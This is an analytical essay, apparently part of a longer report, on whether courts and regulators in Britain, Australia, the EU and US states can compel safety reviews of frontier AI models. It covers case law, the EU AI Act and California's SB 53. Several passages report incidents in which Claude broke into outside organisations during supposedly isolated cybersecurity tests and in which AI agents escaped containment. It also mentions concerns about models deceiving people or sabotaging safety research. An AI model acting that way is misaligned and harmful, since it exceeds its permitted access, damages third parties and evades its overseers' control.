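In February 1989, gunmen murdered Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor. Members of the security forces had colluded with the killers. After talks with the Irish government in 2001, the British government said it would hold a public inquiry if an independent judge recommended one. Judge Peter Cory did so in 2004, and that September the Northern Ireland Secretary assured Finucane's widow, Geraldine, and the House of Commons that an inquiry would take place after new legislation was passed. She objected to the legislation,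 and discussions about the inquiry's terms went on for years. In July 2011 a new government decided against an inquiry and instead asked Sir Desmond de Silva, a lawyer, to review the evidence.

Geraldine Finucane sued, and the UK Supreme Court decided the case in *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019). Lord Kerr, with whom the other judges agreed, set out the test. The claimant must first prove a promise that is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The public body may then depart from that promise only if it shows that doing so is fair, and the court decides what is fair. Kerr also thought, without having to decide the point, that a claimant need not have lost anything by relying on the promise, because otherwise officials could break their word "at whim" to anyone who could not show a tangible loss.

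Courts apply this test much more strictly in some cases than in others. The UK Supreme Court drew on earlier rulings that make a broken promise harder to justify if the authority made it to a specific person or small group, or if they relied on it. The best-known example is *Coughlan* (1999), in which a health authority had promised a few severely disabled people a home for life. A claimant faces "a steeper climb" when a decision raises broad political questions.

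The ministers' promise easily passed the first part of the test, since its only real condition was Cory's recommendation. But Kerr classified it as a statement of policy about procedure, made to the world at large. He wrote that a claimant will find it difficult to hold a government to such a promise if the government changes course in good faith and for genuine policy reasons.

Finucane argued that the reasons were not genuine, that ministers had decided the outcome before consulting anyone and that the Prime Minister had driven the process. The court required clear evidence for such serious allegations and found none. Kerr accepted that the Prime Minister had played an important, perhaps controlling, part and had not followed strongly worded advice from a senior official, Jeremy Heywood. He regarded this as ordinary political judgement. The lower courts had also found that the government,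 though generally opposed to long and costly inquiries, still decided case by case. A fixed policy of refusing them might have broken the rule in *British Oxygen*.

She succeeded on a different ground. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and it requires an effective official investigation when the state's part in a death is in question. De Silva had unrestricted access to documents but no power to compel witnesses, and nobody tested the accounts of those he met. He never questioned one potentially critical witness, who had handled an army informer connected with the case. The Ministry of Defence had told him she was too ill but supplied no medical evidence. The court declared that no investigation had yet met the requirements of Article 2, and left the government to decide what form a further one should take.

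Benn (2026), the current Northern Ireland Secretary, says the government announced a statutory inquiry in September 2024 in response to this judgment. The Patrick Finucane Inquiry held its *Preliminary Hearing* (2026) in Belfast on June 10, nearly 22 years after the promise.

The judges could assess the quality of de Silva's review because Article 2 gives an investigation a purpose: it must be capable of identifying those responsible. The promise to Finucane did not by itself secure an inquiry. A British minister's promise to examine every frontier model would have the same weaknesses, because it would be a statement about procedure, addressed to everyone, on a politically contested subject. A claimant also could not use the Article 2 duty to investigate to demand a review before release, because that duty arises from a death.

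### "Does not have a duty to consider"

In a 1955 case about a magistrate's power to deal with a public nuisance, the High Court of Australia warned against confusing a right that a statute might imply, to call on an official to exercise a discretion, with a duty on the official to do what the person wants. *Padfield* enforces the first. According to *The ‘Fatal Conundrum’ of ‘No-Consideration’ Clauses after Plaintiff M61*, Australian courts ordinarily presume that a statutory power comes with an enforceable duty to consider using it. Australia's Parliament began to rebut that presumption in immigration law in 1989.

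Section 351 of the Migration Act 1958 is typical. It lets the immigration minister replace a tribunal's decision with one that is better for the applicant if the minister "thinks that it is in the public interest". Only the minister personally may use this power, and under subsection (7) the minister "does not have a duty to consider whether to exercise the power", whoever asks and whatever the circumstances. Parliament wanted a way to relax strict visa rules in unusual cases without giving anyone a right to an exception.

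In *Plaintiff M61/2010E v Commonwealth of Australia* (2010), the High Court of Australia considered two similar powers. Two Sri Lankan men had arrived by boat at Christmas Island, where the law prevented them from applying for a visa unless the minister personally allowed it. Officials concluded that neither man was a refugee, and contractors who reviewed those assessments agreed. The government argued that the process had no basis in the statute, so the reviewers did not have to act fairly or apply the law correctly.

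All seven judges held that the reviewers had to follow a fair procedure and apply Australian law, and that they had done neither. The minister had already decided to consider using the powers for everyone in this position who claimed protection, so the assessments were steps taken under the Act. They also prolonged the men's detention. But the court upheld the clause removing the duty to consider, and it would not order the minister to consider the two men's cases. It only declared that the reviews had been unlawful.

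Two years later, in *Plaintiff S10/2011* (2012), the High Court of Australia explained why it matters whether the minister has started to consider using a power. Four people had asked the minister for a favourable decision after their ordinary visa applications failed. Officials had screened their requests under ministerial guidelines describing the cases the minister might wish to see. Chief Justice Robert French and Justice Susan Kiefel held that issuing guidelines was not a decision to consider anyone's case. The minister had declined to consider using the power in all four cases, so nobody owed the applicants a fair procedure at that stage. They had already received a fair procedure when they applied for their visas and sought review.

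These two rulings give ministers an unfortunate incentive not to promise that they will consider every request, because that promise creates legal obligations. A minister who promises nothing has far fewer obligations and can leave officials to filter requests. The High Court limited ministers' freedom to do this in 2023, though on a different ground.

Martin Davis, a British citizen who had lived in Australia since 1997, wrongly believed that he had permanent residency. When he asked the minister to intervene in 2019, an official decided that his case lacked "unique or exceptional circumstances" and closed the file. Under instructions from 2016, officials closed such cases without referring them to the minister. In the High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), three judges explained in a joint opinion that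 the power to intervene, section 351, involves two decisions: whether to consider a case, and then whether the public interest justifies a better outcome. The minister need not make either decision. But Parliament had left the public interest for the minister alone to judge, and because "unique or exceptional circumstances" was an approximation of the public interest, officials who applied that test were making a judgement reserved for the minister.

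The court ruled against the government by six votes to one, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Guidelines for referring cases to the Minister under the Migration Act 1958*. Davis obtained a declaration that the official had exceeded the government's power. Although he had no right to have the minister consider his request, he had standing to seek the declaration because the ruling meant that nobody had yet lawfully dealt with that request.

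Under the joint opinion, a minister may also decide in advance not to consider any case in a certain class, provided the class does not depend on what officials think about the public interest. Burke, as immigration minister, later did this in *Negative Personal Procedural Decision* for requests received since the day of the *Davis* ruling. He refused to consider requests from several groups, such as people outside Australia with no right to return, and from anyone who met none of twelve listed criteria. They could apply again under new instructions. Emigrate Lawyers, an Australian law firm, dates the decision to September 4, 2025.

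After *Davis*, courts can examine who made a decision and whether it stayed within the law. They cannot make a minister begin to consider a case, but if the minister has begun and the process affects someone's liberty, they can also examine whether the process is fair.

### The four wordings in a British or Australian statute

If a British Act used wording A (the agency may review any release), with a public agency in the Panel's place, a claimant would have considerably more to rely on than in the United States. The agency would have to keep open the question of whether to use its power, and it could not refuse a serious request for a reason that defeated the purpose of the Act. A judge could order it to reconsider. In practice, British courts read much of wording B (the agency will consider whether to review each release) into wording A. *Padfield* is an imperfect match because the Act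 in that case had a complaints procedure and the minister conceded that he had to consider each complaint. An Act that let named parties, such as hospitals or power companies, request a review would be closer.

Wording B would still add something, since it covers releases that nobody has complained about. British law also requires more for "consideration" than the Connecticut pardons board's practice of reading out names and pausing. Under *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords decision, a minister must take reasonable steps to find out what is relevant to a decision. An agency that knew only a model's name would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

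Under wording C (the agency will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment), a British court could order the agency to carry out the review. Under wording D (no release without written approval), a claimant could challenge an approval that the agency gave without looking at the model. D sets no standard for approval, so the court would take one from the purpose of the Act. If the agency adopted a policy of ignoring unapproved releases, the claimant could cite *Blackburn* (1968), in which the Court of Appeal was prepared to review the London police's decision not to enforce the gaming laws.

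Standing would also be less of an obstacle, because English courts require only a "sufficient interest" in the matter and have often allowed campaign groups to sue over public questions.

An Australian court would probably reach broadly similar results on the wordings alone, though its rules on standing are narrower. But if the Australian Parliament added the clause from the Migration Act to wording A, the agency could ignore every request, and no court could make it respond. The British Parliament could enact the same clause. A drafter could not sensibly add it to wording B, because the two would contradict each other.

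### The UK AI Security Institute

None of these wordings governs Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. The government set up the institute in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without an Act of Parliament. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In late 2026, the institute still appears to have no statutory power to demand access to models and appears to test them only when developers agree.

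Because the institute belongs to a government department, a claimant could ask a court to review its decisions. But no Act limits its discretion, so the claimant could not use *Padfield* to argue that it had frustrated Parliament's purpose. The continuing duty in *Fire Brigades Union* also came from a statute. And an order to test a particular model would achieve nothing if the developer refused to hand the model over.

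On the remaining ground, legitimate expectation, a member of the public would need a promise about as definite as the one to Geraldine Finucane, for example that the institute will test every model above a stated threshold before release. General descriptions of its work would not be enough, and the institute has said that it is not a regulator. Even if ministers made such a promise, they could probably withdraw it in good faith because of cost or a developer's refusal to cooperate. A developer might have a stronger claim if the institute promised to finish testing its model by a certain date and it planned its launch around that date, because it would be an identifiable recipient that had relied on the promise.

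## Can anyone make the European Commission examine an AI model?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has statutory powers over AI models that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. Under the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in stages, the Commission can demand documents about a model, test it and have it withdrawn from the European market. It has been able to use these powers, through its AI Office, since August 2, 2026. The Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, but it lets the Commission decide whether to examine one itself.

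### What developers must review

The Act's term for frontier models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. This duty to review has a measurable trigger, much like wording C (the Panel will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment). But Article 55 does not expressly require the developer to finish the evaluation before release.

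The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets that deadline for companies that sign it. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories write a safety framework and complete a full risk assessment of each covered model before placing it on the EU market. They go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves. They also arrange independent external evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office receives a report on the model by the time of the launch, so it may first read about the model's risks on the day of release. If the company sends an interim report by then, the full report can follow up to 15 working days later.

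OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is partly a product of it. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 55, while other companies have to show this by other means. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, says that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. A signatory that skips a promised review therefore does not break the law merely by departing from the Code. The Commission could still treat the omission as evidence that the company breached Article 55, and fine it for that breach.

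### What the Commission may do

Every entry in the table except the one on fines follows Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the amended Act.

| Article | Subject | Verb | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitoring of developers | The AI Office "may" take the necessary actions | The AI Office; downstream providers have a right to complain |
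| 90 | Alerts about systemic risk | The scientific panel "may" send one, and the Commission "may" then use its powers | The scientific panel |
| 91 | Documents and information | The Commission "may" request them; the developer "shall" supply them | The Commission, or the panel by a reasoned request |
| 92 | Evaluations of a model | The AI Office "may" conduct them; the developer "shall" give access | The AI Office, in particular after an alert |
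| 93 | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal, recall | The Commission "may" request them | The Commission |
| 94 | Developers' procedural rights | These "shall" apply | The developer concerned |
| 101 | Fines | The Commission "may" impose them, but must hear the developer first | The Commission |

An evaluation under Article 92 is the closest thing in EU law to the review that the Panel might hold. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to determine whether the developer complied with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

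Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

Under Article 93, the Commission can only make requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't include this condition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate".

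The implementing regulation also lets the Commission urgently stop a model from reaching the market if it makes an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act. This is the only clause that clearly provides for blocking a release in advance, and it too uses "may" rather than "must". A developer might challenge this clause, because the Act required the Commission to set the procedure for evaluations and fines, and a ban on a release goes beyond procedure.

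Where "shall" applies to the Commission in these articles, it mostly concerns procedure. For example, the AI Office "shall inform the Board" of the measures it takes after an alert. The Commission also had to adopt rules on how it conducts evaluations, which it did in the implementing regulation of July 20, 2026. None of the articles obliges it to evaluate a model, even after its scientific panel has warned that the model poses a concrete risk.

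### Who can ask

Most people cannot file a formal complaint about a model. Article 85 allows anyone to complain about an infringement of the Act, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Commission's public complaints tool does not cover model developers' obligations under Articles 53 to 55. People who work with a developer can report it anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

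Only downstream providers, which are companies that build an AI system on someone else's model, have the right to complain about a model. A firm that sells medical software based on Claude could complain that Anthropic had not evaluated the model properly, but a hospital that merely feared an attack by the same model could not. The complaint must identify the developer, the facts, the provisions and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says that the Commission "will examine the information received" and will tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible. The Commission does not promise to tell eligible complainants what it decided, or to decide by any date.

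The scientific panel has more influence. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes it as a body of 60 independent experts. National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products in each member state, can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models when they need help with their own work. The Commission may turn down either.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

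The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101. They removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and included a statement that the AI Office should have adequate resources. They also added a provision that applies to AI systems, the products built on models.

The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that one of these systems involves an infringement, it can ask the AI Office to look into the matter. Under the new Article 75(2a), the AI Office "shall" say within four months that it intends to use its powers or give its reasons for not doing so. This is wording B (the Panel will consider whether to review each release) with a deadline and written reasons, for cases that a national authority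 raises.

The new clause refers to any infringement of "this Regulation", so a national authority might try to use it against a developer that had skipped a model evaluation. This would probably fail because the clause relies on enforcement powers that cover systems, not models. The EU's legislators evidently knew how to write a duty to respond, but they did not add one to the chapter on models.

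### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows claimants to sue an EU institution that unlawfully fails to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue. If the claimant wins, the court declares the failure unlawful, and the institution must then remedy it.

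The claimant has to show that the institution had a duty to act, so the action rarely succeeds against a discretionary power. In *Parliament v Council* (1985), the European Parliament complained that the Council, which represents national governments, had never created the common transport policy the treaty required. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this obligation was too open-ended to support the claim. But it found against the Council for failing to open international transport services to competition by a fixed date, because that obligation was definite enough. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Norton v. SUWA* (2004).

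The Commission can lose in court if it fails to carry out a sufficiently definite duty, as it did in *Sweden v Commission* (2015). A regulation gave the Commission until December 13, 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it was waiting for an impact assessment. The General Court, the lower EU court, ruled against it because the duty was clear, precise and unconditional. A claimant who wanted an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act could not point to a similar duty or deadline.

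Even a claimant with a good case can lose an action for failure to act if the Commission replies with a refusal, because the Commission has then defined its position and is no longer failing to act. The claimant must then seek to annul the refusal under Article 263, and the court will hear that claim only if the refusal is a decision with legal effects.

Private claimants also need standing. They must show that the institution failed to adopt an act addressed to them, or one that would have concerned them directly and individually. If the Commission demanded access to a model, it would address that demand to the developer, so a member of the public would almost certainly fail this test. Member states and EU institutions do not have to meet it. The French government, for example, could sue, but it would still have to show that the Commission had a duty to act.

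### Bananas, cars and parcels

*Star Fruit v Commission* (1989) is the standard authority against complainants. Star Fruit, a Belgian banana trader, complained to the Commission that French rules on banana imports broke the treaty. The Commission can take a member state to court for breaking the treaty, but it did not open proceedings against France, so Star Fruit sued it for failing to act. The Court of Justice ruled the action inadmissible. It held that the Commission was not bound to start proceedings, and that its discretion meant individuals could not require it to take a particular position.

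Complainants have done better in competition law, where the Commission investigates companies. Automec, an Italian car dealer whose contract with BMW had ended, complained that BMW was unlawfully refusing to supply it. The Commission declined to pursue the matter, partly because Italian courts were already dealing with the dispute. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that the Commission could set priorities and did not have to investigate every complaint. But the Commission did have to examine carefully the facts and law that the complainant presented, and give reasons that a court could check. Automec lost because the Commission had done both.

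Courts sometimes find the Commission's reasons for rejecting a complaint inadequate, as in *Ufex v Commission* (1999). French express delivery companies complained in 1990 that the French post office was unfairly subsidising its own courier business. The Commission rejected the complaint four years later, saying the practices had ended. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could not dismiss a complaint on that basis without considering how serious the infringement had been and whether its effects still distorted the market.

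The complainants gained much less than this suggests, because the Commission re-examined the matter and rejected their complaint for a second time in 2004. The Court of First Instance upheld that decision in 2007. The dispute took 17 years, which is many times longer than an AI model stays in use.

### Which line would an AI complaint follow?

No EU court appears to have ruled on a downstream provider's complaint under Article 89(2), but a court would probably follow *Automec* rather than *Star Fruit*. The Commission would be dealing with a company, as in competition law, whereas *Star Fruit* concerned a procedure against a member state, in which political judgement plays a larger part. The AI Act also expressly gives downstream providers a right to complain and requires them to give reasons for their complaints. That right would mean little if the Commission could discard complaints without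 reading them. If the Commission opens fine proceedings because of a complaint, the implementing regulation requires it to hear the complainant before closing them.

A complainant could also rely on an exception in *Automec*. The court said that the Commission could not be forced to rule on whether an infringement had occurred, unless the subject of the complaint fell within its exclusive competence. This exception rarely helped complainants, because national courts and authorities can also apply competition law. But Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules on models, so a downstream provider could argue that it is owed a ruling as well as a reasoned reply. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the court's example of exclusive competence was much narrower. It concerned the withdrawal of an exemption that only the Commission could grant.

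The Commission's best argument is that *Automec* rested on competition regulations that required it to tell complainants why it rejected their complaints. The AI Act contains no such rule for models, and the right to be heard arises only after the Commission chooses to open proceedings. The new four-month duty to answer national authorities makes the omission look deliberate. A complainant also cannot safely rely on the general principle of good administration. In *max.mobil*, the lower court relied partly on that principle to review the Commission's refusal to act on an Austrian phone company's complaint, and the Court of Justice overturned its ruling in 2005. But that complaint, like Star Fruit's, was about a member state.

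If *Automec* applies, a downstream provider could require the Commission to consider its complaint carefully and explain any refusal, but not to evaluate the model. The Commission could reply that it had more urgent cases, and a court would probably accept this if the explanation addressed the facts of the complaint. Everyone else is closer to the position of Star Fruit, because the Act gives them no right to complain about a model.

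### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission began using its powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24, 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request under the rules for AI systems, but Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests, so a model developer has to answer.

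The Commission then turned to the summer's accidents, which included the Hugging Face breach and three cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel met on October 9, and on the panel's advice the AI Office sent questions to both companies, according to Punto Informatico. The panel does not appear to have issued a formal alert.

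KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says that OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests for information and that the Commission had their replies by November 24. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a fine or a recall.

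These cases may also settle whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. On that view, the Commission would have little power to examine a model that was safely contained and a week from launch, which is when a review would be most useful. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use, which gives the Commission an argument for stepping in earlier.

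If the Commission opens proceedings and later finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them with a formal decision. But since it seems to be acting on its own initiative, no downstream provider would have a right to be heard before that decision.

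## Do state laws turn a company's published safety framework into a duty?

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks. This gives a company's own safety promises more legal force than the EU gives its Code of Practice. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027.

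### How SB 53 works

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

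The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

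Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. The fourth subject is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 does not specify how this review should work, but it requires the developer to follow whatever process its framework describes.

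A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law does not specify how to count violations, which would matter if a company had skipped the same review for several releases. It also does not provide for a court order requiring the company to conduct the review or withdraw the model.

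A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, including in blog posts and interviews. A company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence does not apply to the duty to comply, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still owe a penalty.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Outsiders can use the report to notice a missing assessment, though less reliably because the law allows redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons.

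### Who can act on a breach

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. SB 53 gives a separate right to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (the serious accidents that developers must report to the state). A developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that it has violated the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. Skipping a review that the framework requires would be a violation.

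An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can grant an injunction that stays in force during an appeal and award attorney's fees to a successful employee. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and share the reports with directors every quarter, so the board should hear about an alleged missed review even if management doesn't want it to.

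These remedies protect the employee but don't make the review happen. The list of protected recipients also leaves out independent evaluators such as METR, so it would not cover contacts like those at issue in Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI.

### The four wordings in a California framework

If a large developer's framework used wording A from the Panel example (the Panel may review any release), the Attorney General could not obtain a penalty for a missed review. The clause makes review optional, so skipping it would not breach the clause, no matter how dangerous the model was.

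Wording B (the Panel will consider whether to review each release) creates a small duty that the state can enforce. The company breaks its framework if it releases a model that the Panel never discussed. The Attorney General can prove this more easily than a member of the public can, because the office can subpoena minutes and emails.

Under wording C (the Panel will review each release that crosses threshold X before deployment), the company risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it skips the review. SB 53 also weakens the argument that "will" merely predicts what the Panel will do. Nobody can comply with a prediction, so a court that accepted the argument would remove much of the statutory duty's effect. "We expect" or "we aim to" would probably still be too noncommittal to breach. The state would also have to prove that the model crossed X, which is hard if the framework leaves that judgement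 to the company.

The company would breach wording D (no release without written approval) if its staff launched a model without the Panel's signature. It would not breach D if the Panel signed without examining the model. But if the company then wrote in its transparency report that the Panel had reviewed the model, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the false statement.

### The incentive to write loosely

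A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, which is the reaction to enforcement that Justice Scalia predicted in *Norton v. SUWA*. A developer that replaces C with A gives up a reputation for strictness but can no longer owe a penalty for missing a review.

SB 53 limits this by prescribing the ten subjects. A framework that did not mention review before deployment would not comply with the law, and the company would owe a penalty for publishing it. It is less clear whether wording A would be enough by itself. The Attorney General could argue that the phrase "as part of the decision to deploy" implies some review each time, and could point out that courts must construe the law liberally. The company would reply that it only has to describe how it "approaches" the subject, and that deciding case by case is an approach. The legislature's findings give the company some support,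 because they state an aim of increasing transparency and leave safety partly to developers' due care.

The Attorney General has the better reading, since SB 53 lists reviewing as part of the decision, not as a step that might come before it. But the state would gain little by winning, because a company could satisfy that reading by writing that its chief executive looks at the test results before each launch. The law does not require an independent reviewer, a minimum length of time or any consequence if the results are bad.

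### Can a company change the text before a release?

A company can also amend its framework shortly before a release. It must publish the new text of any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law does not require advance notice or an official's acceptance of the justification. Read literally, the law would let a developer replace wording C with wording A on Monday, release a model without a review on Tuesday, and publish the change four weeks later.

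The Attorney General could object that a company must comply with the framework on its website, so an unpublished change does not excuse departing from that framework. The 30-day rule weakens this objection because it seems to assume that a change can take effect before publication. A better objection is that a company misleads the public about its compliance if it privately drops a promise but leaves it on its website. A company would avoid both objections by publishing the weaker text before the release.

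Companies can commit to stricter rules than this. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect. A framework's amendment rules are part of the framework, so a developer that ignored them would presumably also violate SB 53.

Companies have changed their safety frameworks considerably since the law took effect. In February, Anthropic loosened its promise to stop unilaterally, but in April it took on a duty to hold an external review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, and California could enforce that duty. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its agents' breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

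None of this is good evidence that SB 53 caused companies to loosen their promises. Anthropic's stated reasons for its rewrite would apply even without the law. But OpenAI now has a second framework, which covers its legal obligations. If only that newer document counts as the framework under SB 53, OpenAI might be able to depart from the stricter review clauses in the older one without a penalty. The state could answer that OpenAI calls the older document the foundation of its approach.

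### Do New York and Illinois add a duty to review?

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and copies most of its text, including the duty of large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is generally similar to the other two laws but also requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

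| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
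| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 at the earliest |

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Wording A is therefore riskier in New York, because saying only that a committee may review a release gives almost no detail. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also adopt rules to implement the law, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements. Those requirements concern information, so the office probably could not use them to make a company review a model.

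One section of the RAISE Act resembles wording D. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, which the developer renews every two years unless something changes. But the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, so a developer could file a complete one without having tested its model.

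Illinois comes closer to a compulsory review. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's framework requirements. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

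The audit examines the company's compliance, not individual models before release. Under wording C, the auditor should find out whether the Panel held each review it owed. Under wording A, a missed review breaks no promise, so the auditor has no breach to report. Because the audit is annual, the auditor might discover a missed review months after the company released the model.

New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law does not, but only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, so an outsider gains little from the difference. Illinois and California require large developers to have an internal process for anonymous reporting. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the state is less likely to learn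 of a missed review.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement to address opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that Newsom then issued an executive order that raises the possibility of placing government-approved auditors inside frontier companies.

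OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wants California to toughen it. One critic told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules would protect established companies from smaller rivals, because staff, monitoring technology and review committees cost money and slow development. This objection is fair against review duties for every developer, but much weaker against duties that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

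### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under that framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

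OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

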